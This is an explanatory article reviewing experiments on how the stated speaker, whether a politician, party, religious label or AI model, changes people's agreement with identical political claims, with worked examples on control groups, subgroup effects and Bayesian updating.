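# How the stated speaker changes agreement with political claims, from politicians to AI

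## What does it mean for a speaker's identity to change how a claim is judged?

A speaker-identity effect is a change in how much people agree with the same text when only their belief about who produced it changes. Psychologists tend to call this the source attribution effect, the term Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues use in *The source attribution effect* (2018). The paper cites a 1936 study by Lorge and Curtiss, and the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1948 argument, which built on that study, that an author's prestige affects how people judge a statement. It also cites a 2002 experiment in which Jews and Palestinians agreed less with a peace plan when they believed it came from the other side.

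Political scientists came to much the same question by studying parties. Leeper and Slothuus (2014), in *Political Parties, Motivated Reasoning, and Public Opinion Formation*, define a party cue as a simple piece of information that links a party to a policy or a candidate. A cue comes from a reader's in-party if the reader supports that party, and from the out-party if the reader opposes it. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, are a new kind of speaker, and researchers now run similar experiments on them.

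Judging a claim partly by who made it can be rational. Most people cannot check most political claims, and Loi (2026) argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that when they can't, the speaker's identity can be evidence about the claim. A later section covers whether readers use a name this way or simply side with their party.

### The basic experiment

The researcher chooses a text, writes several versions that differ only in the attribution (the line naming the speaker), and randomly assigns each participant to one version. Participants then rate their agreement, often from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in everything else, so a difference between their average ratings measures the effect of the name. The comparison has to be between groups because each person can read a text for the first time only once, either with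 the name or without it.

Hanel and colleagues' third study has this form. In the week before the 2016 American election they gave 623 people sixteen quotations, eight from Democratic and eight from Republican politicians, and picked lines whose content did not point to a party, such as Hillary Clinton's "American politics is always an open competition". Some participants saw the true names. Others saw each line under the name of a politician from the rival party, and the rest saw no names at all. (The next section reports what happened.)

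False attributions only work if readers believe them, so careful researchers check whether they do. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that 94.6% of readers who were told that an AI model had produced a message believed this. If half had doubted it, a small difference between groups would have meant very little.

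An unattributed control group, which rates the claim without seeing a speaker's name, is needed to tell whether a name raises agreement or lowers it. Suppose readers rate a sentence 5.0 on average under their own party's leader and 4.0 under the other party's. If the control group's average is 4.0, the in-party name added a point and the out-party name did nothing. If it is 5.0, the in-party name did nothing and the out-party name took a point away. Both cases produce the same one-point gap but call for different explanations, loyalty in the first and hostility in the second. For this reason, *Polarizing Cues* (Nicholson, 2012) separates two possible effects of a leader's endorsement, winning over the leader's own side and pushing the other side towards the contrary position.

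The algebra makes the point quickly. Bullock (2011), in the online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate*, describes an experiment in which participants read a news article about changes to Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. One version had Democratic legislators supporting the changes, another had them opposing, and a third left the parties out. In simplified form the definitions are:

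- effect of the "support" cue = average rating with that cue − average rating with no cue
- effect of the "oppose" cue = average rating with that cue − average rating with no cue
- effect of switching = effect of "support" − effect of "oppose"

The no-cue average cancels out in the last line, so a researcher can estimate the switching effect without a control group but cannot tell from it how much was gain and how much was loss. Loi accepts this limit in a study of how chat systems score arguments under the names of different organisations. The study has no anonymous version, so it shows gaps between sources but not whether any name raised or lowered scores compared with no name.

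Readers in a control group who see no speaker named may still guess at one. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, 39% of participants who were told nothing about the author thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. The effect of naming a speaker is therefore measured against these guesses. In Bullock's cues, Republicans opposed the changes whenever Democrats supported them, so a Democratic reader received an in-party endorsement and an out-party objection together. Comparison with the control shows their combined effect but not how much each contributed.

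### An average of zero

Averaging everyone's ratings together can hide the effect of naming a speaker. In an invented example, 2,000 people, half of them supporters of Party A and half of Party B, rate ten bland political sentences from 1 to 7, and each person's score is the average of their ten ratings. Half of each party's supporters see no speaker, and the other half see the sentences attributed to a Party A senator. The senator's name adds a point to six of the ten ratings for each A supporter and takes a point off six for each B supporter. Scores rise by 0.6 among A supporters and fall by 0.6 among B supporters, so the overall average doesn't change.

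| Readers | No speaker named | Party A senator named | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A supporters | 5.0 | 5.6 | +0.6 |
| Party B supporters | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| Everyone | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

The senator's name affected every reader who saw it, but the bottom row shows no effect because the two groups shifted in opposite directions. The quantity of interest is the subgroup difference, the effect in one group minus the effect in the other, which here is 0.6 − (−0.6) = 1.2 points. Statisticians call this an interaction between treatment and group.

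The average of zero also depends on the mix of partisans in the sample. Gallegos and colleagues' online sample was 49% Democratic and 20% Republican, which is not unusual for such panels. If a Democratic senator's name had the invented effects in that sample and did not affect respondents in neither party, the average effect would be about +0.17. That could be reported as evidence that the senator was persuasive, even though only the proportions of Democrats and Republicans had changed.

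Hanel and colleagues found a very similar pattern in real data, with religion in place of party. In their second study, they gave German-speaking atheists and Christians twenty sayings, twelve from the Old Testament and eight from Greek philosophers. Half the readers saw no source and half saw all twenty labeled as Bible verses. The label lowered atheists' average agreement from 3.70 to 3.56 and raised Christians' from 4.19 to 4.59. It had no detectable effect across the whole sample (p = .86), but its effect clearly differed between the two groups (p < .001). Because the sample had 554 atheists and only 220 Christians, the atheists' small drop almost exactly offset the Christians' larger rise. With equal numbers, the average would have risen by 0.13.

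When a sample splits evenly into two groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' effects is twice the margin on the average effect. A study therefore needs about four times as many people to detect a subgroup difference as to detect an average effect of the same size. For this reason, "We found no difference between Democrats and Republicans" is often weak evidence that the two groups responded alike. Group averages also don't show how individuals responded. A rise of 0.6 could mean that everyone moved a little, as in the example, or that 30% of the group moved by two points and the rest didn't move.

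### How researchers measure party attachment

To compare supporters of different parties, or keen supporters with lukewarm ones, a study has to sort people first. The standard American method comes from the American National Election Studies, a series of academic voter surveys. As DeBell, Krosnick and colleagues (2009), in *Clarification of "apolitical" codes in the party identification summary variable*, set out, its interviewers have used two steps since 1952. They ask whether people usually think of themselves as Republican, Democrat, independent "or what". Those who name a party then say whether they are a strong or a "not very strong" supporter of it, and the others say whether they feel closer to one of the two parties. The answers yield seven categories:

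- 0: strong Democrat
- 1: not very strong Democrat
- 2: independent closer to the Democrats
- 3: independent closer to neither party
- 4: independent closer to the Republicans
- 5: not very strong Republican
- 6: strong Republican

In the 1952 survey, 633 of the 1,729 people in these categories were strong partisans, a little over a third. The pollster YouGov still asks nearly the same questions.

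On this scale, the side of the midpoint gives the party, and the distance from the midpoint gives the strength of partisanship: 3 for strong partisans, 2 for not very strong partisans, 1 for independents who lean towards a party and 0 for independents who do not. Researchers need the distance to test whether strong partisans react more to a name, and the side to test whether Republicans react more than Democrats.

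Some five-point versions of the scale put everyone who first answers "independent" in a single middle category. Others count leaners as weak supporters of the party they lean towards and keep the middle for people who lean neither way. The choice matters because leaners resemble party supporters more than they resemble pure independents, according to ICPSR's *Party Identification*, a teaching guide to the election surveys. A study that groups leaners with independents may therefore appear to show that independents react to party names, when the reaction comes from the leaners.

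Many experiments measure only part of this, or something different. Gallegos and colleagues asked participants for their party but not how strongly they identified with it, so their data cannot show whether strong partisans differ from weak ones. In their study of politicians' quotations, Hanel and colleagues combined four answers into one continuous score: self-placement from liberal to conservative, closeness to each party on a 0–100 slider, and how happy the person would be to see Clinton, and then Trump, become president. That score mixes ideology, party and liking for Clinton and Trump.

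It also matters when researchers ask participants about their party. A text that praises or attacks a party might change how strongly readers say they belong to it, so researchers who asked afterward would be sorting people by a result of the experiment. Bullock sorted participants by an answer they had given beforehand. When asked again at the end, 95% of the earlier Democrats and 94% of the earlier Republicans gave the same party.

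Researchers can randomly assign the speaker's name, but they cannot assign respondents' party. In *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, a critical review of a book on American partisanship, Coppock (2025) argues that the book's experiments credibly estimate the effects of party cues but are not evidence about the effects of stronger partisanship. If strong partisans react more to a name, the reason may be their attachment to the party, or it may be their age, their interest in politics or anything else that goes along with that attachment.

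### Where AI comes in

In this experiment, an AI can be the stated source of a claim, a source people suspect of partisan bias, or an advocate for one side. Studies of these roles address different questions, but reports often conflate them.

Studies of AI labels vary only what readers are told about how a text was produced. Gallegos and colleagues used GPT-4o to write short messages for four policy positions, such as paying salaries to college athletes, and gave 1,601 Americans one message each. Participants were told that the message came from an "expert AI model", that it came from a human policy expert, or nothing about its author. This is the closest match to the basic design, because the wording of each message stayed the same and no political party was involved.

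In studies of perceived bias, all participants know that the speaker is an AI, and the researchers vary which side participants think it is on. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic question with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of a view that most academic economists reject. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. Others read that it had biases in no particular direction, and a control group saw a blank screen. Participants later rated ChatGPT on a scale from "strong left-wing bias" to "strong right-wing bias", to check that the warning had changed what they believed. Unlike the basic design, this one doesn't use a fixed text. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, so ChatGPT was answering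 different messages. The study therefore measures the warning's whole effect, including its effect on the conversation.

In the remaining case, AI produces the words but a partisan appears to speak them. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American adults talk with a chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican and either shared or opposed the participant's view on a chosen issue. They randomized party and view independently, which is hard to do with human partners because a person's party usually gives away their opinions. Every chatbot had a party, so the estimates compare partisan chatbots with one another, using the in-party chatbot that agreed with the participant as the baseline. This case also includes politicians who issue statements drafted by AI, where the speaker is not the author. Readers may see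 the politician's name, a notice that AI wrote the text, or both, so a study has to vary the two separately to learn which matters.

### Agreement, trust and persuasion

Studies also differ in what they measure. Agreement is a rating of the claim itself, and it can change with the named speaker even when the text gives no reasons, as is true of most of the sayings Hanel and colleagues used. Trust in the source is a judgement of whether the speaker is honest, accurate or worth consulting again. Opinion change is the difference between a person's view before and after reading an argument. Someone who rates a policy 6 out of 7 both before and after reading a trusted ally's case for it agrees strongly but has not been persuaded.

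Gallegos and colleagues measured several of these separately, all on scales from 0 to 100. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average after people read the messages. The same readers rated the messages' accuracy at about 64 and their own willingness to share them at about 45. These measures are not interchangeable, and the paper cites earlier work in which ratings of a political message's quality did not reliably track how persuasive it was.

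The difference is clearest when one treatment moves the outcomes by different amounts. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group, belief in the economic misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had read the strongest warning about ChatGPT, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. General trust in AI chatbots dropped by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so a survey that measured only trust would have made the warning look minor. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants felt warmer towards the other party after talking with an out-party chatbot that agreed with them, but their own positions on the issue hardly moved.

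## How much does a politician's name change agreement with the same words?

Across experiments, adding a politician's or party's name to a text shifts people's average rating of it by between almost nothing and about a third of the scale. The largest shifts come from small studies of committed student partisans judging an unfamiliar policy. In larger, more varied groups rating short statements, the shifts are usually less than a sixth of the scale.

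### Prestige and peace plans

In 1936, Lorge and Curtiss published one of the early experiments of this kind, conducted with 99 unemployed adults in New York. Participants rated their agreement with 50 short political and economic quotations on a five-point scale and, for each one, picked which of two names they thought was the author. For example, a line about people with and without property came with the names of Karl Marx and John Adams, the second American president, who wrote it. Two to four weeks later, participants rated the same quotations again with only the true author's name shown. They had also rated how much they respected each person's political opinions.

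Ratings tended to rise when the true author was someone the reader respected more than the person they had guessed, and to fall when it was someone they respected less. Bigger gaps in respect went with bigger changes. But this evidence is weakened because readers supplied the first name themselves. Someone may have guessed Marx because they disliked the line about property, rather than disliking the line because they thought Marx wrote it.

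In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) varied who was said to have written a peace plan. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli plan less favourably when it was credited to the Palestinians than when it was credited to the Israeli government. Both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it. Maoz and colleagues call this reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a compromise because an opponent proposed it. This is somewhat reasonable for peace plans, since an adversary's offer probably suits the adversary.

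### When a party backs a detailed policy

A policy with concrete terms gives readers more to judge by than a slogan does. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave American students an invented newspaper report about a welfare proposal. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance, food stamps, housing subsidies and a guaranteed job afterwards. The harsh version paid $250 a month and stopped for good after 18 months. No real American programme was more generous than the first version or less generous than the second.

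Cohen tested each of the two plans with two different endorsements. In one, 95% of Democrats in the House of Representatives and 10% of Republicans supported the plan; in the other, the percentages were reversed. The endorsement is a party cue rather than a change of author, because the parties back the plan but do not write the report. Cohen picked 48 liberals and 31 conservatives for their strong views, and they rated the plan from 1 ("extremely opposed") to 7 ("extremely in favor").

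| Readers and plan | Democrats back it | Republicans back it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, generous plan | 5.22 | 3.75 |
| Liberals, harsh plan | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, generous plan | 2.38 | 6.13 |
| Conservatives, harsh plan | 3.00 | 4.86 |

Across both plans, liberals' average support was 5.46 when Democrats backed the plan and 3.15 when they did not. Conservatives' average was 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 without it. The terms of the plan had no detectable effect of their own on either group's support. The highest score came from conservatives rating the lavish plan that Republicans backed. Cohen had not predicted this, but plans generally got more support when they went against their backers' reputation.

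That first study had no control group, so it could not show whether party endorsements raised support for one plan or lowered it for the other. In the second, 54 liberal students read one of the plans, and about half of them saw no mention of parties. Those students preferred the generous plan, rating it 4.75 compared with 3.31 for the harsh one. Democratic backing raised the harsh plan's rating by 1.69 points to 5.00, and Republican backing lowered the generous plan's by 1.55 points to 3.20. Conservatives in a third study saw both plans side by side. Their rating of the generous plan rose from 3.00 to 5.00 when Republicans supported it, and their rating of the harsh plan fell from 4.71 to 3.57 when Democrats did.

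The text varied slightly in the early studies, because the reports quoted politicians arguing for and against the plan, and these quotations changed with the endorsement. Cohen therefore ran an extra experiment with 29 liberals that left the quotations out. Support for the generous plan still dropped, from 5.20 to 4.07, when readers learned that Democrats opposed it.

The effect also appeared in a task closer to political action. In the fourth study, 49 liberals read about a job-training programme and then wrote an editorial that they believed would inform policy. With no party named, 76% wrote in favour, but when Democrats were named as opponents of the programme, 71% wrote against it. Yet participants in the first three studies ranked their party's position among the least important influences on their view, well below the details of the policy.

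These striking numbers come from very small groups. The first study had about nine students in each of its eight groups, and Cohen had selected them for strong attachment to a party and strong feelings about welfare. The plans were also new to them. In a newer study by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague, described in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), people who received clear policy information relied less on party cues. Barber and Pope's *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), covered in the section on strong partisans, also compares the influence of party and ideology.

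### Sentences that almost everyone accepts

Hanel and colleagues, by contrast, mostly used sentences that contain little to disagree with. Their four studies had a total of 2,182 participants from Germany, Britain and the United States.

In the first study, 162 atheists, mainly from American and British Facebook groups, rated eight verses that appear in both the Old Testament and the Tanakh, the Jewish scriptures, so the researchers could truthfully use either label. Atheists gave the verses 4.45 out of 7 with no label, 4.45 with the Tanakh label and 4.12 with the Bible label. The drop from no label to the Bible label narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .054), but the difference between the two labels was clear. The researchers noticed that many posts in the Facebook groups mocked the Bible and hardly any attacked Judaism, so the label seems to matter most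 when it names a group that readers see as an opponent.

The second study is the one with German-speaking atheists and Christians, whose opposite reactions to a Bible label cancelled out in the overall average. The pattern varied with the kind of saying:

- On eight agreeable verses, the label lowered atheists' agreement by 0.38 and raised Christians' by the same amount.
- On eight lines by Greek philosophers that falsely carried the Bible label, Christians' agreement rose from 3.90 to 4.41 and atheists' hardly moved.
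- On four harsh verses that nearly everyone rejected, the label made no detectable difference to either group.

Atheists already rated the harsh verses at about 1.6, which left little room for a drop.

The third study moved to politics, with the American quotations that readers saw under true names, false names or no names. (The researchers also told half of the participants to think carefully and half to answer quickly, which made no consistent difference.) Results came as regression slopes, which give the change in agreement for each one-unit move towards the Republican end of the researchers' political score. A unit appears to be about one standard deviation, since the slopes would otherwise be implausibly large. Adding up the published coefficients gives these slopes:

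| Name shown | Lines by Democrats | Lines by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.16 | +0.20 |
| A Democrat | −0.56 | −0.66 |
| A Republican | +0.59 | +0.55 |

When the lines were shown without a name, people on the Republican side agreed with all of them slightly more than people on the Democratic side did, perhaps because some were patriotic. The same lines appealed more to people on the Democratic side when they carried a Democrat's name. It hardly mattered whether the attribution was true, since Democrats agreed with Republican politicians' lines under a Democrat's name about as much as with lines Democrats had really spoken.

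The coefficients suggest that, for a reader one unit away from the average, a name from the reader's own side added roughly 0.2 to 0.8 points compared with no name, and a name from the other side subtracted roughly 0.5 to 0.9. For a reader at the average, every kind of attribution lowered agreement, by 0.03 to 0.17 points, though only two of the four drops were statistically significant. Strong supporters reacted more than weak ones.

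The fourth study tested even blander statements on 632 British adults. The researchers adapted ten statements from a standard questionnaire about personal values, such as "It is better to be loyal to our friends", and credited them to Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister at the time, to Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, or to nobody. Neither politician had said any of them. The instructions described all the statements as coming from "influential British politicians", so even the control group was told that politicians had made them. The researchers split the statements into two sets of five and used the second set as a check on the first.

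Corbyn's name had a clear effect in both sets. It raised agreement by about 0.2 points for a reader one unit to the Labour side of average and lowered it by 0.6 to 0.8 points for a reader one unit to the Conservative side. May's name did not detectably change how agreement varied with readers' politics in either set. Hanel and colleagues suggest that Corbyn was the more polarizing leader. May's name still differed significantly from Corbyn's in how it divided the two sides, so a study without a control group would have reported a two-sided party effect and missed that it came mostly from Corbyn's name.

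The researchers tested ten statements in three conditions each, and all thirty average ratings were between 4.69 and 6.21, above the scale's midpoint of 4. On average, a name changed how strongly people agreed with these statements but did not turn agreement into disagreement. However, each average combines Labour and Conservative supporters, so a name could still have moved a smaller group from agreement to disagreement.

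Afterwards the researchers asked participants how convinced they were that May and Corbyn had really made these statements. In the first set of statements, the effect of Corbyn's name was about seven times larger among the people with the least doubt than among the doubters, for whom it was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no such pattern in the second set and treat the evidence as inconsistent. If the first result is right, the average effect understates the effect of a name on readers who fully believe the attribution.

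To compare the studies, Hanel and colleagues converted the difference between two groups' ratings into an overlap. If each group's ratings form a bell curve with the same spread, and the centres are *d* standard deviations apart, the curves share a proportion 2Φ(−*d*/2) of their area, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Atheists and Christians were about 0.74 standard deviations apart without labels, an overlap of 71%, and about 1.45 apart with Bible labels, an overlap of 47%. With labels, the overlap between Democrats and Republicans fell from 83% to 55%, and between Labour and Conservative supporters only from 94% to 84%. The measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show that a Democrat's name reversed which party agreed more.

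### True labels on contested positions

Most of these attributions were false or invented, but *Labelling affects agreement with political statements of right-wing populist parties* (Neumann, Thielmann and Pfattheicher, 2020) used true ones, on positions that voters dispute. The 16 statements came from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German application that matches voters to parties, and Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing populist party, had endorsed all of them. One called for an annual limit on asylum seekers and another for a return to a national currency. Half of the 221 participants saw the statements with the AfD's logo and a note that the party endorsed them, and the rest saw the statements alone.

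The AfD label lowered average agreement from 3.20 to 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 5. That average depends heavily on who took part, because most participants disliked the AfD. Beforehand, their average agreement with the party's general positions was 1.88 out of 5. The label lowered agreement by an estimated 0.43 points among people who gave the party the lowest score, made no estimated difference at the middle of the scale, and raised agreement by an estimated 0.38 points among people who gave it the highest. The estimate for supporters is less certain, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.74, because few participants liked the party.

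### Separating the speech from the speaker

Politicians choose their words to suit their supporters, so it is hard to tell whether they change voters' views or repeat them. *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) addressed this problem by using speeches in which Barack Obama and Donald Trump each argued on both sides of immigration. The researchers took two clips from one address by each president, one calling for tighter enforcement and the other for protecting some immigrants, and had a voice actor record the same four texts.

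The researchers ran the experiment online around the 2020 presidential election, with 7,125 Democrats and 5,974 Republicans. Each person heard one recording or none. People who heard the president's version learned who was speaking, while those who heard the actor's version learned only that an actor was reading a presidential speech. Everyone then answered 16 questions about immigration, and the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

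If C is the index in the group that heard nothing, A the index after the actor's version and P the index after the president's, the calculation in simplified form is:

ln[(1 + P) / (1 + C)] = ln[(1 + A) / (1 + C)] + ln[(1 + P) / (1 + A)]

The left side is the total effect of the president's speech. The first term on the right is the effect of the message, and the second is the extra effect of the messenger. The two add up to the total because (1 + A) cancels. The researchers add 1 to each value because some people score 0 on the index, and 0 has no logarithm.

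The table gives the results as percentage changes in the index. A plus sign means listeners moved further towards their own party's usual view of immigration, and a minus sign means they moved away from it.

| Speech | Republicans: message | Republicans: messenger | Democrats: message | Democrats: messenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, enforcement | +3.3 | +0.3 | −3.7 | +1.3 |
| Obama, enforcement | +2.9 | +1.7 | −4.2 | −3.4 |
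| Trump, protection | −2.7 | −4.1 | +0.8 | −1.5 |
| Obama, protection | −5.1 | +1.8 | +2.8 | −1.0 |

Seven of the eight message effects are statistically significant or nearly so, although the speeches contained little factual evidence. Only two messenger effects reach that level, Trump's among Republicans when he argued for protection and Obama's among Democrats when he argued for enforcement. Trump accounted for 60% of the total change in the first case, and Obama for 44% in the second. When each party heard its own leader's out-of-character speech, the gap between the parties' views shrank by about 30%, and roughly half of that came from the leader. Cohen's first study also found, unexpectedly, that a party's backing had more influence when the party took a position that was out of character.

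Trump's name could still matter where the measured messenger effect is near zero, because listeners may have already guessed that he gave the speech. Afrouzi and colleagues asked the actor's listeners which president they thought had given the speech, and wrong guesses were most common for the two out-of-character clips. A Republican who has already guessed that a speech about border enforcement is Trump's learns little from hearing Trump's voice. (The next section covers why surprise matters.) The comparison also can't separate the effect of the name from that of the president's voice and delivery, which an actor reading the same words can't reproduce exactly.

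Another possible explanation was that simply hearing a president puts people in a partisan mood. To test this, the researchers played some participants a speech in which Obama or Trump pardoned a Thanksgiving turkey. Neither party's views on immigration changed detectably.

### Comparing the sizes

Cohen's study and the one by Hanel and colleagues both used seven-point scales, so their changes in points can be compared directly, although Cohen's participants gave one rating to a policy and Hanel's rated several sentences. The German scale has five points, but dividing each change by the length of its scale (6 for a scale from 1 to 7, 4 for a scale from 1 to 5) makes the results comparable. All the figures below compare a named source with no named source.

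| Readers and source | Change in points | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen: liberals, harsh plan, Democrats in favour | +1.69 | +28% |
| Cohen: liberals, generous plan, Republicans in favour | −1.55 | −26% |
| Cohen: conservatives, generous plan, Republicans in favour | +2.00 | +33% |
| Hanel and colleagues: Christians, Bible label | +0.40 | +7% |
| Hanel and colleagues: atheists in the first study, Bible label | −0.33 | −6% |
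| Hanel and colleagues: Americans one unit from average, own side's names | +0.2 to +0.8 | +3% to +14% |
| Hanel and colleagues: Americans one unit from average, other side's names | −0.5 to −0.9 | −9% to −15% |
| Neumann and colleagues: highest support for the AfD | +0.38 | +10% |
| Neumann and colleagues: lowest support for the AfD | −0.43 | −11% |

The speech experiment does not belong in this table because its index measures opinion change. Participants gave their own views on immigration in general and did not rate the speech. The president's extra effect was about 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100 in one significant case and 2.4 in the other. A shift of that size across 16 questions on a familiar issue may matter more than a larger shift in the rating of one sentence about loyalty to friends.

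Researchers often compare studies that use different scales by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. This helps less here because Cohen chose people with very similar politics. Their answers varied by only about one point within each group, which makes the same change look bigger. Cohen's studies also used long reports about an unfamiliar policy and showed lopsided support from a whole party, while the others mostly used short statements and a single name or logo. Any of these differences could explain Cohen's larger effects, and none of the experiments varied them one at a time.

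## Why does the name matter, and when does it matter less?

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why a speaker's name changes agreement. The name may change what readers take the words to mean, give them a clue about whether the claim is sound, appeal to their group loyalty, or change only their survey answers. Experiments give the most support to the name as a clue, although people overrate their own side's credibility. A name tends to matter less when readers know what a policy would do, when they suspect the speaker's motives, and when the words alone give them the same information.

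### Four explanations

In *The doctrine of suggestion, prestige and imitation in social psychology* (1948), Solomon Asch proposed that when a new name changes people's rating of a sentence, it is usually because they take the sentence to mean something different. Thomas Jefferson, for example, wrote that "a little rebellion now and then is a good thing". Readers who know this may picture a noisy protest, while readers who think Lenin wrote it may picture a violent revolution. In *Opinion and social pressure*, Asch later doubted that anyone can usually change a person's judgement of something without first changing what that person knows or assumes about it.

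Voters can also use the name as a shortcut. Few have studied air traffic control, but many know roughly what their party stands for, so the party's support suggests to them that a policy serves goals they share. Robison (2021), in *Partisan influence in suspicious times*, contrasts this view with one based on group identity, in which people attached to a party want to fit in with it and defend it, so they readily accept what suits the party and argue hard against what doesn't. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a preferred conclusion.

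The remaining possibility is that the name changes people's survey answers but not their views. They might answer to show loyalty rather than to report what they believe, which is called expressive responding. They might also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect.

These explanations lead to different expectations about when a name should matter:

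| Explanation | Where the name should matter most | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Vague sentences | Wording that allows only one reading |
| Shortcut | Unfamiliar policies, trusted speakers, surprising positions | Facts about the policy, doubts about the speaker's motives |
| Loyalty | People strongly attached to a group | Very little, because loyal readers explain away awkward facts |
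| Answer only | Surveys where a partisan answer costs nothing | Payment for accuracy |

Figures leave less room for reinterpretation than slogans do, but names still change how people describe them. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed Americans small declines in unemployment and inflation and asked whether each had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. One version of the question mentioned President Obama, a Democrat, and the other mentioned the Republican Congress. Scoring the answers 100, 50 and 0, they found that people rated the same numbers 5 to 10 points lower when the question mentioned the opposing party. A drop of that size is equivalent to 10 to 20% of respondents moving down one answer. Asch's explanation could still cover part of this, because "better" is vague.

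### The shortcut as arithmetic

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much a speaker's word should count. In terms of odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false), it is:

new odds = old odds × P(speaker backs the claim, if true) / P(speaker backs the claim, if false)

In an invented example, a mayor says a bus lane will shorten commutes. Anna and Ben both start by thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false, so their starting odds are 1. Anna trusts the mayor and expects the mayor to back 80% of true claims like this and 20% of false ones. Ben thinks the mayor often gets transport wrong and expects the mayor to back 40% of true claims and 60% of false ones.

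- Anna's new odds are 1 × 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, a probability of 80%.
- Ben's new odds are 1 × 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, a probability of 40%.

After reading the same sentence, the two readers have moved in opposite directions and are now 40 percentage points apart, and neither has reasoned badly. A third reader who thought the mayor equally likely to back true and false claims would not change their estimate. For a policy opinion, "true" would mean something like "this would serve the things I care about", so readers with different values can disagree about how reliable the same politician is and both be right.

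The formula also explains why surprising positions can count for more. Suppose a president known for strict immigration policy would call for tighter enforcement in 95% of cases where it was a good idea and 90% of cases where it wasn't. The ratio is only 1.06, so the speech moves a reader from 50% to 51% confidence that tighter enforcement is a good idea. If the same president would call for protecting immigrants in 20% of cases where that was wise and 5% where it was unwise, the ratio is 4 and the reader moves from 50% to 80% confidence in that position. This fits the results of Afrouzi and colleagues, who detected an extra effect of the president only in speeches that were out of character. *Can Leaders Persuade*, an earlier version of their paper, reports that leaders persuade when listeners consider them reliable and did not expect the message, a pattern it describes as consistent with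 Bayesian reasoning.

Readers also have to judge whether several speakers are independent. If three people each back a claim with a ratio of 1.5 and formed their opinions separately, the ratios multiply to about 3.4, and an undecided reader reaches 77%. If all three are repeating what one party leader told them, the ratio of 1.5 counts only once, and the reader should reach only 60%.

### Overrating one's own side

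Readers can do this arithmetic correctly and still go wrong if they misjudge a speaker's reliability. In *Fact Polarization*, Burdea, Minozzi and Woon asked 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans whether political and economic statements were true, and kept the statements on which the two groups were equally accurate. They then asked other participants how many out of 100 members of each party had answered correctly. On average, these participants thought their own side was about 9 percentage points more accurate than the other.

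People with the coldest feelings towards the other party overrated their own side the most. The researchers found little consistent evidence that the strength of people's identity or their knowledge of a party explained the bias. This makes it hard to say whether partisans reason badly. Someone whose dislike of a party lowers their estimate of its reliability, and who then follows Bayes' rule perfectly, will behave much like someone who rejects whatever the party says. Burdea and colleagues point out that existing evidence on why partisans disagree about facts fits either explanation.

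Partisans show a similar bias in judging independence. *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence* (Young, Madsen and De-Wit, 2025) describes an experiment with 351 people, which confirmed that people who disagree about which of two groups is more independent move further apart after hearing conflicting testimony from both. In surveys of 507 people in Britain and 300 in the United States, supporters of each party saw their own side as more independent than the other. The gap was large, at more than 0.8 standard deviations in both countries. Those with the biggest gaps also had the most polarized beliefs, even after accounting for strength of partisanship and dislike of the other side. The surveys cannot show whether the polarized beliefs or the favorable view of one's own side came first.

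Trust in a speaker only partly carries over into agreement. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2025) describes an experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. When the messenger came from their own party rather than the other one, Republicans' trust in the messenger rose from 3.04 to 4.07 on a scale from 0 to 10, but their support for the technology rose only from 3.48 to 3.85. Democrats' trust rose from 4.51 to 5.77 and their support from 5.54 to 5.95. This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts, because the messenger's word is only one of several considerations in judging the policy.

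A partisan source can also make a message less credible. Arceneaux et al. (2025), in *Popularity or partisanship*, ran the same study on 803 American teenagers and 1,000 adults. Both groups found messages less credible when they were partisan and when they went against the reader's own views. The two effects did not interact, so partisanship hurt a message's credibility about as much whether readers agreed with it or not. If only loyalty mattered, partisanship should have hurt credibility less when readers agreed with the message.

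### Do people mean what they answer?

Researchers usually test for expressive responding by paying people for correct answers, so that those who answer out of loyalty stand to give up money. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) did this around the 2024 American presidential election, when Democrats and Republicans forecast very different rates of inflation. Paying for accuracy narrowed the gap by about 70%.

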